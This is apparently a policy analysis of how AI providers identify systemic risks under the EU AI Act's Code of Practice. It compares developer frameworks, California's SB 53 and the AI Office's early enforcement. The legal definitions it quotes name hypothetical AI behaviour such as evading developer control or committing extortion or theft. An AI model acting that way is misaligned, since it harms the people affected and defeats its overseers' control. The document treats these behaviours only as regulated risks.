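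Anthropic's version is broader, covering research that could rapidly shift the global balance of power, in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. According to the February report, this could happen even if people stayed in control of the models, so loss of control doesn't cover the whole risk. The risk also looks much like concentration of power, one of the Code's own examples. Anthropic could reasonably present it as a provider-identified risk, but has published it as part of a voluntary policy.

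Anthropic's evaluations in this area currently focus on AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than other fields. Carey predicted that developers would favour risks they could measure technically. OpenAI's measurability criterion and the slow progress on manipulation also support that prediction.

No provider has published a fifth risk, but some may have identified one. Under the Code, providers select risks for each model and send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but publish only summaries. Still, a provider that had found a serious additional risk would have little reason to omit any mention of it from its summary, since users and other developers might need to know.

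Weak searches may be part of the explanation. The Future of Life Institute looked separately at how companies try to find unknown risks. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other areas posed severe risks. Anthropic's policy at the time had no specific measures for finding new risk areas before release, and OpenAI's framework relied on adversarial testing and on rewards for people who report flaws. Such rewards work well for finding new ways around a known safeguard, but they are much less likely to reveal a harm for which no safeguard exists, because nobody has defined that harm as a flaw.

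### What a full account would contain

METR's example framework, written for a hypothetical developer, shows what is missing from the real frameworks. METR based it mainly on the Code, but cautions that it may not fully comply and does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

The example separates listing risks from selecting them. The developer always selects the four specified risks and chooses others using criteria close to the Code's characteristics and sources. Most usefully, the developer promises to go further than the Code and publish, for each model, the specific risks it considered and its "reasons for including or excluding them".

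In an entry, a developer might explain that it considered discrimination in hiring, tested its new and old models on matched CVs, found no more bias in the new one, and concluded that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. Someone who disagreed could then dispute the test or the legal reading, which they could not do with a list of four risks and no reasons.

METR's example also shows how a developer can narrow a risk it isn't allowed to drop. Its sample tier for CBRN risks leaves out nuclear weapons, because AI can't overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material, and radiological weapons, because they would probably kill relatively few people. OpenAI likewise focuses on biological and chemical threats.

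The nuclear argument is fairly strong. The radiological one is weaker, because a "dirty bomb" could make part of a city unusable and cause panic without killing many people, and the Act also counts harm to public security or society as a whole. Readers can spot this problem because METR gives its reasons.

### California's fixed definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, settles by definition much of what the Code leaves to a search. A catastrophic risk under the law is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

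- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Parts of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follow this law closely. The framework's description of loss of control includes the same four crimes as the law, which are not in the Code's definition.

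A fixed definition is easier to apply and enforce because every developer starts with the same list and can't shorten it by doing a poor search for risks. But only the legislature can add to the list, which does not include harmful manipulation.

The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If criminals used a model to defraud 40,000 people in separate incidents, each losing $50,000, the total loss would be $2 billion. That is twice California's threshold, but the rule would count each $50,000 loss separately. Under the EU's definition, a provider could identify this as a systemic risk if it was specific to high-impact capabilities and met the other conditions.

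The EU's law is more flexible than California's, but this has so far made little public difference. OpenAI's single framework for the EU and California covers the three areas in California's definition and harmful manipulation, which the Code requires. The EU's open search for risks has not publicly added any others.

### The first information requests

The AI Office worked informally during the first year of the rules. The European Commission explains that providers sent the Office information and took part in "technical compliance dialogues", which remain its preferred tool. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also had formal powers to demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

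The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, which *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) mentions.

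Accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright. Mondaq's figure is therefore probably the total for both groups.

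The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Whether a company received a request does not show whether it met its obligations. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

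The safety questions concerned security, independent outside evaluation, and monitoring of models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess systemic risks and their sources. Those questions may have covered risk identification, but these accounts include no question about which risks a provider had considered and rejected.

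According to Mondaq, a model provider that ignores a "Simple request for information" or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

These requests show what the Commission wants to know, but they come before a possible formal investigation and don't establish that any provider has broken the rules. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no finding on whether a provider had identified its systemic risks properly, so AI providers had no decision like the one against Temu to learn from.

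### Who checks the answers

Shortly before the new powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the powers had 36 people. With about ten companies answering safety questions, that is fewer than four people per company, and the same people may also have to evaluate models and follow up on incidents.

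The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, roughly four times the number now working on safety.

The AI Office has outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Scientific Panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. These experts can help judge whether a test was sound. Finding a risk that a provider left out takes longer because someone has to repeat part of the search, so a small team will probably concentrate on risks that providers have already named.

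### Fundamental rights in the Commission's statement

In its notice of 3 August 2026 on the start of enforcement, the European Commission gave examples of the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. It named the four specified risks and added "threats to fundamental rights".

The addition is striking because civil society groups had fought to keep such threats on the compulsory list. But a news notice can't amend the Code, and the words "such as" before the list mean its items are only examples. The Commission was probably describing the Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. It didn't explain which threats to rights are serious enough to count as systemic risks, or how they relate to high-impact capabilities.

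Even so, after the notice, a provider whose records contain no analysis of fundamental rights can no longer plausibly claim that it thought the Commission cared only about the four risks. OpenAI's public list has no category for fundamental rights, and the company may have to explain why.

In October, Commissioner Virkkunen said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, and named biological weapons and terrorism as possible future dangers.

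Lawmakers have dealt with one threat to rights directly. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Both harms had been on the Code's disputed second tier. A ban doesn't depend on a provider identifying the risk first, so it deals more reliably with a known harm, but it can't replace the search for unrecognised ones.

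### Official guidance on the Code's wording

Providers may eventually get more help interpreting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It bases its interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose, and turns the results into priorities and a checklist.

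Commitment 8 affects identification indirectly, by dividing responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could ask its assurance staff to check which candidate risks the risk owners rejected, as well as how they managed the risks they kept.

The same methods would also help with Commitment 2, which governs identification. EU law has a principle, *effet utile*, that favours readings that give a rule practical effect, and a compulsory search would have very little effect if a provider could ignore whatever it found. This supports a modest requirement that a provider should be able to give a reason, tied to the Act's definition, for rejecting each serious candidate.
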